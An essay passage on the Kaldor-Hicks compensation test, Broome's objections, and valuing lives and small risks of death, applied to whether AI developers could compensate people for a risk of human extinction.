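John Hicks endorsed the test later that year, but he gave more attention to the losers. He wrote that most reforms had gone ahead without compensation, so economic progress had "accumulated a roll of victims". He didn't think the winners always owed compensation, since that was a question of distribution. But he urged economists to consider each reform together with some scheme for compensating the losers, and to judge the effects of both before approving it. If the taxes that paid for the scheme would reduce production,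 that loss counted against the reform.

### One winner and nine losers

Suppose ten people live around a lake and one of them wants to run noisy boat trips. She would gain $100. Each of her nine neighbours would need at least $8 to put up with the noise. She could pay them the total of $72 and still have $28 left, so the trips pass the test.

| | Boat owner | Each neighbour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
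| No trips | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Trips, with nothing paid | +$100 | −$8 | +$28 |
| Trips, with $8 paid to each neighbour | +$28 | $0 | +$28 |
| Trips, with $10 paid to each neighbour | +$10 | +$2 | +$28 |

The test depends only on the total, which is the same in the last three rows. But the vote would be nine to one against the trips if the neighbours got nothing, and unanimously in favour if the owner paid them $10 each.

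The philosopher John Broome, in *Trying to value a life* (1978), thought most people already recognised that the test was invalid unless the winners actually paid the losers. If they do pay, the test becomes the "rather harmless" Pareto criterion. Broome adds in *The Value of Life in the Social Cost of Carbon* (2024) that neither Kaldor nor Hicks argued that a change that passes the test is an improvement. They showed that economists could apply the test without comparing people's wellbeing, which doesn't make it correct.

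Kaldor's defenders could say that he was only dividing the work. The economist finds the $28 surplus, and politicians decide who gets it. This is reasonable if the politicians do their part, but Hicks's list of victims suggests that they often haven't.

Kaldor and Hicks also claimed only that passing the test is enough to make a change an improvement. So even if AI failed the test, that alone would not show that building it was wrong.

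### Changes that pass in both directions

In 1941 the economist Tibor Scitovsky showed that the test can give contradictory results. *Scitovsky Reversals and Practical Benefit-Cost Analysis* (Just, Schmitz and Zerbe, 2012) discusses an example by the legal philosopher Jules Coleman. Two people, here called Anna and Ben, own some wheat and cotton. Both would rather have one unit of each good than two units of only one.

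| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 2 wheat | 1 cotton |
| After the change | 1 wheat | 2 cotton |

The change passes because Ben could give Anna one of his two units of cotton. She would then have one unit of each good, which she prefers to the two units of wheat she started with. Ben would have one unit of cotton, as he did before.

Undoing the change would also pass the test. Anna would get her second unit of wheat back and could give it to Ben. He would then have one unit of each good, which he prefers to two units of cotton, and Anna would be no worse off than if the change had stayed in place. By this test, each situation is better than the other.

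Scitovsky suggested approving a change only if it passes the Kaldor-Hicks test and reversing it would fail the test. But Terence Gorman showed in 1955 that this stricter test can produce circular rankings, in which A is better than B, B is better than C, and C is better than A.

Just and colleagues reply that such reversals are rare in practice. With unchanged technology, they arise only if somebody wants less of a good as they get richer. With new technology, they arise only if society becomes able to produce more of some things but less of others. They also disappear if the winners actually compensate the losers. This is more reassuring for a new road or a better seed than for superintelligence, which might bring more medicine but leave people with less control over their future than they have now.

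Applied economists usually add up what the winners would pay and subtract what the losers would accept, as with the $100 and the $72. In 1974 Robin Boadway showed that this is different from testing whether the winners could compensate the losers. Actually paying compensation would change what people buy, and therefore prices, and at the new prices the winners might be unable to compensate the losers in full. Feldman says that applied economists have to hope that relative prices won't change too much and "make a leap of faith". Such stability seems least likely with a technology that might transform the whole economy.

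### The weight of money

In Broome's main counterexample, a rich man named Dives lives in a castle, and the hovel of Lazarus at his gate slightly spoils his view. Dives would pay a substantial sum to have it moved, and Lazarus is so poor that he would accept that sum to live in a worse neighbourhood. If Dives has the hovel moved and pays nothing, the change passes the test, even though it seriously harms a poor man to slightly improve a rich man's view.

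The boat trips can have the same problem. Suppose a dollar matters ten times as much to each neighbour as to the boat owner. Her $100 then matters to her only as much as $10 would to one of them, while they lose $72 between them. The trips still pass the test, because it leaves out how much a dollar matters to each person.

The test was designed to leave this out, because including it would mean comparing people's wellbeing. Broome argues that nobody can avoid the comparison. An economist who subtracts the neighbours' dollars from the owner's and concludes that the trips are worthwhile has in effect assumed that a dollar matters equally to all ten people.

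### Lives in the carbon cost

This assumption has much larger effects when governments put a price on lives. In 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) revised its social cost of carbon, the dollar value of the harm from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. Deaths made up more than half of that harm. The agency valued them by what people would pay to reduce their own risk of dying, which it assumed was proportional to a country's income per head. Broome calculates that the agency valued one Swiss life about the same as 20 Bangladeshi lives.

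The agency said that these figures showed what people on different incomes would pay, not the worth of their lives. It used them because its other cost-benefit analyses also use the Kaldor-Hicks test. Broome finds this "shocking". He argues that the figures were meant to guide decisions towards the best result, so using them amounts to treating a Swiss life as 20 times as valuable, whatever the agency says. He also points out that the agency doesn't follow the test within the United States, where it gives every American life the same value even though rich Americans would pay more than poor ones to avoid a risk.

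A better argument for the agency's method is that spending more on a poor family's safety than they would choose to spend themselves could leave them worse off. If a government spends $500 protecting the family from a danger they would pay only $50 to avoid, they might well have preferred the cash for other things they need.

Broome accepts that analysts should respect how each person ranks different goods. He would multiply the amount a person would pay for each good, including food and housing, by a single weight, set for each person so that a year of healthy life counts equally for everyone. He admits that this is only approximate, because some healthy years are better than others and people in richer countries tend to be happier. But happiness rises far more slowly than income, so the difference in happiness can't justify a ratio of 20 to one. His method seems fairer than the agency's,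 though it requires the comparisons between people that Kaldor hoped to avoid.

The US government has since largely abandoned the carbon cost, for other reasons. Clark (2025), in the White House memo *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154*, repeated President Trump's charge that the calculation suffers from "logical deficiencies" and politicisation. According to Argus Media, the memo told agencies that they would have "few to none" occasions to put a money value on emissions, and that when they did, they should count only effects within the United States unless the law required more. Deaths in Bangladesh would then usually be left out of the calculation. Bloomberg Law's *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health* (2026) reports that the EPA will also stop calculating the monetary value of lives saved when it sets new clean air rules, because it considers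 its past figures too uncertain.

### Whether losses even out

Supporters of the test can reply that it is unfair to judge policies one at a time, because a government makes thousands of decisions and someone who loses from one may gain from the next. Suppose each of the ten people at the lake takes one turn as the winner in ten projects like the boat trips. Each person gains $100 once and loses $8 nine times, ending up $28 ahead without anyone paying compensation. Accepting every project that passes the test would then benefit everybody and save the trouble of arranging payments each time.

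Real policies don't give people regular turns at winning. If chance picked the winner of each project, about a quarter of people would still be behind after 50 projects, and about 3% after 500. The results are worse if the same people keep losing, which is especially likely for poor people because the test gives their losses so little weight. Lazarus could lose his home to one rich neighbour after another and never win.

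Still, this is probably the best defence of the test for everyday decisions about roads and tariffs. It doesn't work for a gamble with human extinction, because there would be no later policies to help people recover, as there are after a bad tariff. Repeating the gamble doesn't help either, since extinction would also wipe out the gains from earlier rounds.

A supporter could instead argue that people alive today have benefited from many inventions that harmed others, so perhaps it is now their turn to bear a risk. But a newborn has had hardly any of those benefits, while a 70-year-old in a rich country has had a large share. Also, few of those inventions put everyone's life at risk.

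Hicks mentioned another reason not to compensate the losers, which he called the "typical hard-boiled attitude", that they should have allowed for the risk. He thought this was probably decisive for ordinary inventions that raise productivity, though not in every case. The argument depends on people being able to prepare, as a weaver might have done by learning another trade before a power loom took his job. A farmer in Malawi has no way to prepare for superintelligence killing everyone.

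### Applying the test to AI

Anyone applying the test to AI has to decide who the winners and losers are, and in which outcomes the winners could pay. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) presents an economic model in which ordinary households can't buy the founders' stakes and other private shares that would gain most from a sudden leap in AI. If humanity survives, the leap may raise or lower the households' share of total consumption. The paper counts AI development as Kaldor-Hicks efficient if households and AI owners together come out ahead in the outcomes where people survive. The owners could then compensate any households that had lost income.

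The paper argues that households might still reasonably want to veto an efficient project, because they can't insure themselves against losing income. This is a useful way to think about such losses, but the efficiency calculation leaves out extinction, so a project could count as efficient however likely it was to kill everyone. In this model, a higher chance of extinction even weakens the households' motive for a veto, because the model gives extinction a value of zero and the outcomes in which they are alive but poorer become less likely.

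The possibility of extinction makes it matter when economists apply the test. If they apply it after the outcome is known, a successful launch may pass, but a launch that kills everyone leaves no winners who could compensate the losers. The test provides no way to combine these two results into a decision made beforehand. Hicks noticed a similar limitation in his own theory, writing that his conditions for an efficient economy "can make no allowance for risk" if economists apply them only after the event.

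If the test is applied before the outcome is known, the winners are the people whose prospects improve. Suppose again that a launch has a 25% chance of killing everyone and otherwise adds 20 years to every life. The woman with terminal cancer gains about 15 years on average, and the healthy newborn loses 5. Comparing the gain with the loss requires a price for each year of life. Jones puts it at about $250,000 for an average American. If people in a country with a twentieth of the income would pay a twentieth as much, their price is $12,500.

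| | Woman's gain | Newborn's loss | Result for the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman in the rich country, newborn in the poor one | $3.7 million | $62,500 | passes |
| Woman in the poor country, newborn in the rich one | $186,000 | $1.25 million | fails |

The same numbers of years are at stake in both rows, and only the two people's incomes differ. The prices are also doubtful, because they are estimated from small risks, and the newborn's parents might demand far more to accept a large one. A full calculation would need a price for everyone alive and a decision about whether to include people who haven't been born yet.

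The winners would also need something to pay with. Before the launch, the woman has no extra years to sell, and a developer has only its existing wealth and whatever it can borrow against future profits. After a successful launch there might be plenty of money, but the newborn would no longer need compensation, because she could expect to live 100 years instead of 80. She loses only if the launch kills everyone, including her and anyone who could have compensated her.

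## Why payment cannot make up for death or extinction

A similar problem arises with a single death, even when others survive to pay. In *Trying to value a life*, Broome asked how a government should judge a project that will kill somebody. He assumed that the winners would actually pay the losers, and that the project would go ahead if the winners could pay every loser enough to accept it.

Broome simplified the case by supposing that the victim dies immediately and can't leave money to anyone. No finite sum can then compensate the victim, because money is no use to the dead. The project's cost is therefore infinite, and the people who gain from it can never cover that cost.

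The test seems to rule out far too many projects. Broome imagined one that would spare millions great suffering but would certainly kill one person. The test rules it out however large the benefit, but he thought a single death couldn't outweigh everything else.

### Pricing the risk instead of the death

In 1969, the economist E. J. Mishan proposed a way around this difficulty. When a government approves a tunnel, nobody knows which workers will die building it. Each faces only a small extra risk, and people accept small risks for modest sums. Mishan added up those sums and counted the total as the cost of the project, instead of what the eventual victims would demand for their lives.

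Other economists adopted the idea. In *How to value a person's life*, Broome (2022) argues that they did so to rescue the compensation test, but should have abandoned the test because of the infinite prices.

His original objection was that using Mishan's method takes advantage of people's ignorance. Suppose a project will certainly kill some people, and their names will be available tomorrow. If the government decides today, it can compensate everyone cheaply for a small risk of death, and the project passes. If it waits a day, the people on the list will refuse any sum, so the project's cost becomes infinite and it fails. Similarly, if a computer has already worked out the names and put them in a sealed box, the project passes as long as nobody opens the box.

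In another version, the government knows who would die but hasn't told anyone. For example, it might want to close the only treatment centre for a fatal disease when its own laboratory has test results showing who is ill. If it keeps the results secret, it can pay everyone a small amount for the chance that they have the disease.

Mishan's method can also favour the deadlier of two projects. If one will kill a known person and another will kill a thousand people whom nobody can yet identify, the first has an infinite cost and the second a finite one. Very small risks may have no cost. If people ignore a one in 10 million chance of death, a country of 50 million could kill five people at random and count their deaths as having no cost. A one in 10 million chance of human extinction would also have no cost, although it amounts to 800 deaths on average.

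Mishan had defended his method by saying that economists accept each person as the best judge of their own interests. If someone takes a sum of money in return for a risk, that sum is the cost of the risk, even if they have misjudged the odds. Broome replied that the accuracy of the odds didn't matter, because knowing a probability is "only a certain sort of ignorance". Whoever is going to die would refuse any sum if they knew they would die. Even without knowing who that is, the government knows that no payment would be adequate for them.

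He concluded that the ex post valuation is the right one because it measures what the project does to people, while the ex ante valuation measures only what they expect from it.

Hammitt and Treich (2007), in *Statistical vs. Identified Lives in Benefit-Cost Analysis*, show that the same reversal can happen when nobody is certain to die. With some illustrative figures, their example works as follows. Two people each have $100,000 and would otherwise be sure to survive the year. Neither has any heirs, and both value money in proportion to their chance of living to spend it. To accept a probability x of dying, each needs a payment C such that

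(1 − x)(100,000 + C) = 100,000

which gives C = 100,000x/(1 − x). A project would give each of them $12,000 and impose an average risk of 10%.

| | First person needs | Second person needs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither knows who is in more danger | $11,111 | $11,111 | $11,111 |
| Both know that the first person's risk is 20% and the second's is zero | $25,000 | $0 | $12,500 |

The project passes in the first row and fails in the second, although the expected number of deaths is 0.2 in both. Hammitt and Treich measure welfare by the average of the two people's expected utilities. The project raises this average by the same amount whether or not the two people know their own risks. The result changes only because the required payment grows faster than the risk. As x approaches 1, C becomes infinite, which is Broome's case.

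### The replies of 1979

In 1979 the *Journal of Public Economics* published three replies to Broome, along with his answer. The replies came from James Buchanan and Roger Faith, from Michael Jones-Lee, and from Williams (*A note on 'trying to value a life'*, 1979).

Buchanan and Faith held that the only test of whether one project is better than another for everyone is the "expressed or revealed unanimity of all persons affected" (quoted in Usher 1985, *The Value of Life for Decision Making in the Public Sector*). Usher sides with them against Broome. On their view, if every tunnel worker accepts the money for taking the risk, the project is an improvement by the workers' own standards. One of them will die, but that doesn't cancel the agreement, just as someone who buys a losing lottery ticket can't ask for a refund.

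This reply can deal with the secret test results, because people haven't validly agreed to something if the government is hiding the facts from them. It is less convincing about the sealed box, which anyone could open. It also changes the reason for approving the project. Compensation was supposed to ensure that nobody ended up worse off, but Broome is right that the worker who dies is worse off. Buchanan and Faith can say only that the worker agreed to take the chance. That makes the agreement the justification for the risk, even if the payment persuaded the worker to agree.

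For AI, their test would require the agreement of eight billion people, which brings back the universal veto that Hansson thought unrealistic.

In his reply, *Why Broome does not sweep clean*, Jones-Lee attacked the assumption that victims can't leave money to anyone. Linnerooth (1982), in *Murdering Statistical Lives . . . ?*, quotes him pointing out that people can make bequests and care about their dependants, so money has value to someone about to die. A parent might even accept certain death for a large enough gift to the children. Jones-Lee thought it was easy to construct paradoxes about selfish people without heirs, but much harder to provoke the same outrage with real-life examples.

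Feldman (1997), in *Probabilistic Value of Life vs. Deterministic Value of Time*, calculates such a price for a hypothetical person who spends $25,000 a year, holds life insurance worth three times that, and accepts small risks at a rate of $5 million per expected death. In his model, this person would be indifferent between living and dying if death added $67.5 million to their estate. Feldman distrusts the studies behind the $5 million figure, so the exact amount means little, but it is finite.

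Jones-Lee is therefore right that an ordinary death need not have an infinite price. But under Mishan's method, a project can still pass while the box is sealed and fail once somebody opens it. If the project's benefits came to $20 million for each person it killed, for example, it would pass at the sealed-box price of $5 million a death and fail at the open-box price of $67.5 million. Linnerooth accepts Jones-Lee's point about bequests but still thinks Broome is essentially right, because most people who want to look after their families would rather stay alive to do so.

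### When nobody is left to pay or be paid

Sudden death without heirs is an unusual way for a tunnel worker to die. A sudden extinction would kill everyone that way.

After an ordinary death, there is usually someone to receive a payment. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) describes the American rules while discussing lawsuits against the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva that some people feared would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. A victim's family may recover money for their own loss, and the estate may recover money for any pain the victim felt before dying. But the law generally awards nothing for the death itself, so someone who instantly kills a person with no family or loved ones may owe nothing.

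If AI killed everyone, even payments to families would be impossible, because the victims' children, the developer's shareholders and the judges who might have ordered payment would all be dead. *The Black Hole Case* observes that a quick end to the world might count as costing nothing by the logic of American law. By the compensation test, it would cost an infinite amount. Neither answer sensibly measures how bad extinction would be.

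Jones-Lee's reply also fails in the case of extinction, because it relies on surviving heirs. If Feldman's imaginary person knew that everyone they cared about would die too, the estate would be worthless to them, and no addition to it could compensate them.

The loss of heirs also affects how people should price a small risk. In Feldman's model, the more someone cares about their heirs, the less money they demand for risking their own life, because their death is a smaller loss to them if their heirs inherit the estate. With one set of figures, someone who values money in their estate twice as much as money they spend themselves would accept risks at $1 million per expected death, and someone who values it about five times as much would ask for nothing. Feldman considers this a serious fault in the standard method.

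Extinction would leave no one to inherit an estate. Setting the estate's value to zero in the same model raises the second person's rate from nothing to about $1.2 million, even before they consider their children's deaths. Prices that economists estimate from dangerous jobs may therefore understate what parents would want for accepting a risk that they and their children would die together. Money paid in advance would still have some use, since people could spend it before the catastrophe, but it couldn't restore anything afterwards.

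### When nobody knows whether anyone will die

In Broome's example, the government knows that somebody will die but not who. With AI, everyone would be a victim of extinction, but nobody knows whether it will happen.

This weakens his argument considerably. In the original sealed-box case, the government knows in advance that it would reject the project after opening the box, whichever names were inside. If the box instead contained a perfect prediction of whether launching an AI system would kill everyone, the government wouldn't know in advance what it would decide, just as Teresa didn't know whether she would release the gas.

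Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve extend their version of the argument to choices in which one option might turn out worse than the other but could never turn out better. The extended argument would rule out an AI system that risked extinction and offered people no benefit, but not one that might also cure cancer.

Broome's argument therefore doesn't show that a risk of extinction has an infinite cost, but it does show that a developer shouldn't leave the box sealed. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve similarly think that a decision-maker who could learn the facts without effort or expense has no excuse for relying on people's ignorance.

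Learning about AI risk takes time, during which people die of other causes. Suppose one more day of research would settle whether AI would cause extinction, and that AI could save all of the roughly 170,000 people who die that day if developers didn't wait. Waiting would still save more lives on average if the risk of extinction were above about 0.002%. Real research would take much longer and might settle nothing, so this calculation shows only that developers should do any quick and informative test first. For longer delays, they would need to weigh the deaths against the research progress, as Bostrom tries to do.

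Broome still prefers to value outcomes, although he now defends this differently. In *The Value of Life in the Social Cost of Carbon*, he argues that a risk is bad only because of what it is a risk of. On this view, a one in 10,000 chance of death is one ten-thousandth as bad as death, whether or not anybody knows who the victim will be. So even when it is uncertain whether anyone will die, a government can estimate how bad extinction would be and multiply that by its probability.

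This procedure requires comparisons between different people's wellbeing, which Broome rejected in 1978. But it suits AI much better than the earlier argument, because it gives serious weight to the deaths of eight billion people without putting an infinite price on them. Broome notes that his method counts only the wellbeing of individuals, so it may not capture all the badness of human extinction if the species has some further value.

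### An infinite loss at any probability

Someone might insist that losing the whole of humanity really is an infinite loss. *The Black Hole Case* tries out this assumption with a formula that lawyers use to decide whether a precaution is worthwhile:

R = P × L

Two physicists who studied the collider had concluded that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever". If this means that the probability of an accident is zero, the price of the risk is also zero. If it means that the probability is one in a trillion, the price is infinite, because the loss is infinite.

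If extinction counts as an infinite loss, comparing expected losses can't tell us which risks to take, because any positive probability multiplied by infinity is infinite. Crossing a street has some tiny chance of leading to human extinction, as Häggström observes, and so does staying at home. Banning AI would leave humanity exposed to asteroid impacts and supervolcano eruptions, which Growiec and Prettner list among the existing risks of extinction, and which AI might conceivably help to prevent. The expected loss is therefore infinite with or without a ban, and a 10% risk of extinction counts the same as a risk of one in a trillion.

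Infinite prices for individual deaths cause the same problem. A woman with terminal cancer and no heirs might need an infinite payment to accept an AI ban that took away her only chance of a cure. Broome conceded that a cost-benefit analysis might not automatically reject a project that both kills people and saves lives.

One way to avoid the difficulty is to choose whichever course has the lowest chance of extinction, and consider other benefits only to break a tie. This rule would distinguish a 10% risk from a one-in-a-trillion risk, but it would also require people to give up every other good thing for the slightest reduction in the risk, which hardly anyone would accept.

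Another approach is to give extinction a large but finite price. Richard Posner, an American judge and legal scholar, put it at $600 trillion, which he considered very conservative, and calculated that an earlier accelerator, on Long Island, would make a net loss of about $100 million. *The Black Hole Case* then changed two of his guesses, the value of a life and the benefits of the research, by 30% to 40% and got a net gain of $1.1 billion. A finite price avoids the paradoxes of infinity, but the result can still depend almost entirely on the guesses.

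### What failing the test shows

Broome didn't think that a project must be wrong if it kills people. He compared the compensation test with one that used roses instead of money. No number of roses could make up for a major loss, so many projects would have an infinite cost in roses. We would conclude that roses are a poor measure of large losses, not that all those projects are wrong. Money is a better measure, but in Broome's words it "is not long enough to encompass life and death".

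Jones-Lee objected that people can exchange roses for other things. Linnerooth therefore imagines a rare rose that needs sunshine to survive. It lasts a few hours in drizzle but dies within seconds in a downpour. If the rose were offered as compensation for bad weather, it would be worth least when the weather was worst. Money offered as compensation for death has the same defect, because it loses its value to people as they become less likely to live long enough to spend it.

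The infinite price also depends on asking what a victim would accept. Broome considered asking instead how much money someone could lose before they were as badly off as if they were dead. He called the idea "conceptually staggering", though some people might think the answer was finite. Linnerooth shows that the answer is finite only if some level of poverty or debt would be as bad as death. The question is easier for smaller risks. Growiec and Prettner estimate that, in one of their scenarios, a typical person would give up at least 70% of their consumption every year to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction.

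Asking how much money people would accept to bear a risk treats them as entitled to safety, while asking how much they would pay to avoid it treats safety as something they have to buy. Linnerooth thinks that taking away someone's chance of survival raises a different moral issue from failing to improve it. If that is right, people threatened by AI have a good case for being asked how much they would accept, even though the answer may not be a finite amount.

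Broome concluded that the compensation test can show that a project should go ahead, provided the winners actually pay, but can never show that it shouldn't. If the winners can't compensate everyone, the project helps some people and harms others, and it might still be good on balance. Broome found no reason to think that the winners from a good project must always be able to compensate all the losers. Because no payment can make up for a death, the test can't be used to decide whether a project that causes one should go ahead.

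A vaccination campaign that saves a million people and kills one fails the compensation test, at least if the victim has no heirs. So critics of AI can't argue that launching a dangerous system is wrong just because the developer could never compensate the dead. They would need a further principle, such as that nobody may impose a loss they couldn't compensate, but that would forbid the vaccination campaign too. They could restrict the principle to people who haven't agreed to the risk, but a vaccination campaign may include infants, who can't consent. Or they could restrict it to very large losses, but then they would have to say how large the loss must be, and how probable.

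The test doesn't justify developers' projects either. A company might promise everyone a share of its profits after a successful launch. That could divide the gains fairly among the survivors, but it wouldn't compensate anyone for extinction.

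## Paying people in advance for bearing the risk

A developer can't compensate people after an extinction, but it could pay them beforehand. Workers in dangerous jobs already receive higher wages whether or not an accident happens. If everyone received enough to make the risk worth taking by their own estimate, launching the AI would be an ex ante Pareto improvement, meaning that nobody would expect to be worse off. Broome's objection that such payments exploit people's ignorance has less force here, because nobody knows whether AI will cause extinction. Advance payment is probably the best remaining case for compensation, but it depends on how much people would need and whether anyone could provide it.

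### The value of a statistical life

Economists price small risks of death using the value of a statistical life, which is the rate at which people trade money against small changes in their risk of death, scaled up to one expected death. *Valuing reductions in the risk of death in benefit–cost analyses* describes the usual method, which is to divide the amount a person would pay by the change in risk. If someone would pay $1,000 to avoid a one in 10,000 chance of dying, the value of a statistical life is $10 million. The figure is the same for the neighbours of the storage tank, since each would accept $1,000 to bear a risk of that size. It doesn't mean that anyone would agree to die for $10 million.

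The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which the department keeps up to date, gives a value of $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012 because prices and incomes rose.

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) applies this method to extinction. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk is worth $100,000 to each American, which is more than a year's output per person in the United States (about $85,000). The sum is large, but it would protect perhaps 40 years of remaining life, and people could spread the cost over a decade or two. Jones also notes that the United States lost nearly 4% of its output during the Covid-19 pandemic as people tried to avoid a disease that killed about 0.3% of the population, although he doesn't claim that this was the right amount.

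How much a country should spend on safety depends on how far the spending reduces the risk. Jones's main case assumes a 1% risk of extinction in ten years' time. Half of this risk would remain however much the country spent, and spending a whole year's output would remove half of the rest. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of output every year for the decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. This counts only the interests of people alive now. If the country also cares about an equal number of future people, the best share rises to 29.5%.

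Spending nothing is best in this model when, approximately,

ξ × T × W < 1

where ξ is the fraction of the removable risk that a year's output would eliminate, T is the number of years available, and W is the value of the lives threatened by the removable risk, measured in years of output. In the main case this gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so some spending is worthwhile. If spending were five times less effective, the result would be 0.6 and the country should spend nothing. Jones ran the model 10 million times with different assumptions. The best share averaged 8.1% of output, but it was zero in a third of the runs.

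These figures treat extinction as no worse than the sum of everyone's individual deaths. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, questions whether governments value preventing it even that highly. She estimates that the United States has spent about $3 billion on defence against asteroids, and guesses that this halved the risk. Those numbers imply a value of only about $750,000 per American life, a tenth of the figure Jones uses for a life ten years from now. She suggests that people may mind extinction less than everyone's individual deaths, that they may struggle to judge tiny probabilities, or that countries may hope others will pay.

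The figure could also be low because deflecting asteroids is cheap. Someone who buys a $20 smoke alarm hasn't shown that they would refuse to pay more to survive. Chevalier rules this explanation out by assuming that further spending would work as well as the first $3 billion did, but she accepts that the assumption may be wrong. Asteroid budgets are therefore weak evidence about what people would want in return for bearing a risk from AI.

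### Why small-risk prices fail for large risks

Multiplying the value of a statistical life by the risk gives a reasonable price only when the risk is small. *Physical distancing versus testing with self-isolation for controlling an emerging epidemic* warns that the value needs adjusting for large changes in risk. It applies this to risks of nearly 1% a year, several orders of magnitude larger than those US regulators usually price.

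A simple model shows why. Let death have a utility of 0, and let a person's utility while alive be

u(c) = 5 − 1/c

where c is their consumption and c = 1 is what they consume now. Their utility is currently 4, and no amount of consumption can raise it to 5. Suppose any catastrophe would happen immediately after the launch, so that they enjoy the payment only if they survive. They should accept a probability p of dying if

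(1 − p)(5 − 1/c) ≥ 4

which, for risks below 20%, rearranges to

c ≥ (1 − p)/(1 − 5p)

The table compares the payment this requires with two alternatives. One scales up the price of a very small risk, and the other uses the utility function 4 + ln c, which has no upper limit.

| Risk of death | Rise in consumption if the small-risk price is scaled up | Rise needed with utility 5 − 1/c | Rise needed with utility 4 + ln c |
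|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| 10% | 40% | 80% | 56% |
| 19% | 76% | 1,520% | 156% |
| 20% | 80% | no finite sum is enough | 172% |
| 50% | 200% | no finite sum is enough | 5,360% |

With the first utility function, the required rise is more than fifteenfold at a 19% risk, and at 20% no payment is enough. Even infinite wealth would give the person only an 80% chance of a life worth 5, which is no better than their current certainty of a life worth 4. Linnerooth mentions a "maximum-acceptable risk", a risk short of certain death for which nobody could compensate the person, which is 20% here. The limit is lower for someone whose life already gives them a larger share of the utility they could ever have. For example, it is about 14% for the function 7 − 1/c, which Jones used in his earlier work on AI.

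With utility 4 + ln c, every risk short of certain death has a price, although the price of a 90% risk is about four quadrillion times the person's present consumption. The two functions give almost the same price for a 1% risk, so wages in dangerous jobs, which involve much smaller risks, can't show which function is right.

Comparing rich and poor people provides a better clue. The economist Danial Lashkari's *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* cites studies suggesting that people who are 10% richer value small reductions in risk about 5% to 10% more. The function with an upper limit implies an increase of about 24%, while the logarithmic one implies 13%. This counts against the upper limit, but comparisons between ordinary incomes reveal little about whether people would still care about money after a fifteenfold rise.

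Lashkari also raises the possibility of ambiguity aversion, a dislike of gambles with unknown odds. A person with this aversion might judge each choice by the worst probability they consider plausible. If they thought the risk from AI could be anywhere between 1% and 20%, and their utility had the upper limit, no payment would satisfy them, even if most experts favoured 1%.

Another drawback of paying in advance is that people have to spend the money before the launch to benefit in every outcome. Suppose someone has 40 years left, the danger comes in ten years, and their consumption rises only until then. If their annual utility is 5 − 1/c, where c is consumption relative to its current level, they would need 14% more consumption to accept a 1% risk and 150% more to accept a 5% risk. Above about 8.3%, no sum would be enough, because even unlimited consumption for ten years wouldn't make up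 for the chance of losing the other 30.

### What people would pay and what they would accept

Jones's $100,000 is a willingness to pay, the most a person would give up to avoid a risk. The compensation needed is their willingness to accept, the least they would take to bear it. The two are close for a 1% risk in the simple model with an upper limit, at 3.8% and 4.2% of consumption, but they are far apart for larger risks.

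Suppose the same person already faces a 10% risk and could pay to remove it. Their expected utility is 0.9 × 4 = 3.6. A completely safe life is worth 3.6 when

5 − 1/c = 3.6

so c is about 0.71. They would therefore give up at most 29% of their consumption to be safe, but would demand 80% more to accept the same risk if they were safe to begin with. At 20%, they would pay 44%, while no finite sum would persuade them to accept. A person can't pay more than they have, but there is no such limit on what they can demand.

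The choice of measure can therefore decide whether a project goes ahead, even when people's preferences and the odds stay the same. Suppose a launch carries a 10% risk and the developer values it at 50% of everyone's consumption. If people have a right to safety, the developer would have to offer them 80%, so it can't afford to launch. If the developer has a right to launch, people would have to pay it to stop. They would offer at most 29%, so the developer would refuse and launch.

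Giving developers that right would also reward threats, since anyone able to start a dangerous project could ask for money to stop. Chevalier sees a similar problem between countries. If the United States restricted AI at great cost to itself, a poorer country might deliberately increase the risk to gain from it.

In surveys, the gap is often wide even for small risks. *The Willingness to Accept Value of Statistical Life* (Guria, Leung and colleagues, 2005) describes a survey in New Zealand in 1997 and 1998. Interviewers asked people to imagine that their household had to move and could choose between two areas. One had the same road risks and living costs as their present home. The other had lower living costs but a 20% higher risk of death or injury on the roads. A computer adjusted the difference in living costs after each answer to find the point at which people would switch. Interviewers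 also asked what people would pay for greater safety, and the difference between the two measures was very large.

Guria and colleagues discuss several possible reasons for the gap. Money may be a poor substitute for safety, or people may mind losses more than they value equal gains. Some people may be bargaining, or giving an extreme answer to protest against a government that exposes them to danger. In one experiment, people named prices for consuming a harmless but foul-tasting substance, and the gap shrank after repeated auctions. In another, the gap disappeared for a chocolate bar but persisted for a small risk of food poisoning.

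If the gap is a mistake that people correct with practice, that is some reason to use the lower figure. But people can't practise selling their safety from extinction and learn from the result. And if they demand more because losses really matter more to them, a developer that pays only the lower figure hasn't compensated them.

### Where the money would come from

The owner of the storage tank could pay the neighbours with money from customers in other towns. A risk of extinction from AI would fall on everyone, so no outsiders could fund the payments. If ten equally exposed people each paid the other nine the same amount, they would all end up with what they had at the start. The result would be the same if a government taxed everyone equally to fund an equal dividend.

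If people in every country demanded the same multiple of their income as Jones's Americans, compensating everyone for a 1% risk would cost about 1.2 years of world output. Developers could borrow against future profits, but this wouldn't create more food or houses today. The lenders would have to consume less so that others could consume more, and they would need compensation too, since a launch could also kill them.

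Transfers can still help when people's prospects differ. A rich patient who expected AI to save her life might pay others to accept the launch. But the total that such patients could offer is limited by their wealth, and many of the people who most need a cure are poor.

Full compensation for everyone must therefore come mostly from output that AI adds, because people would have received ordinary economic growth anyway. For a 10% risk, the simple model requires average consumption to be 80% higher than it would otherwise have been. If AI raised growth from 2% to 10% a year, reaching that level would take about eight years. That is possible if AI succeeds, but nobody can hand out those goods before AI has produced them. Payments made before the launch could at best come from the gains of earlier and safer systems.

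Reducing the risk may be a better use of money than compensating people for it. Halving a 10% risk cuts the required rise in consumption from 80% to 27%, and everyone benefits from the added safety at once. Jones asks whether governments should tax the chips used for AI and spend the revenue on safety research. The economist Joshua Gans thinks the only way currently known to deal with the risk is to slow AI's progress drastically. If so, reducing the risk would also delay the extra output meant to pay for compensation.

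### Dividends and shares

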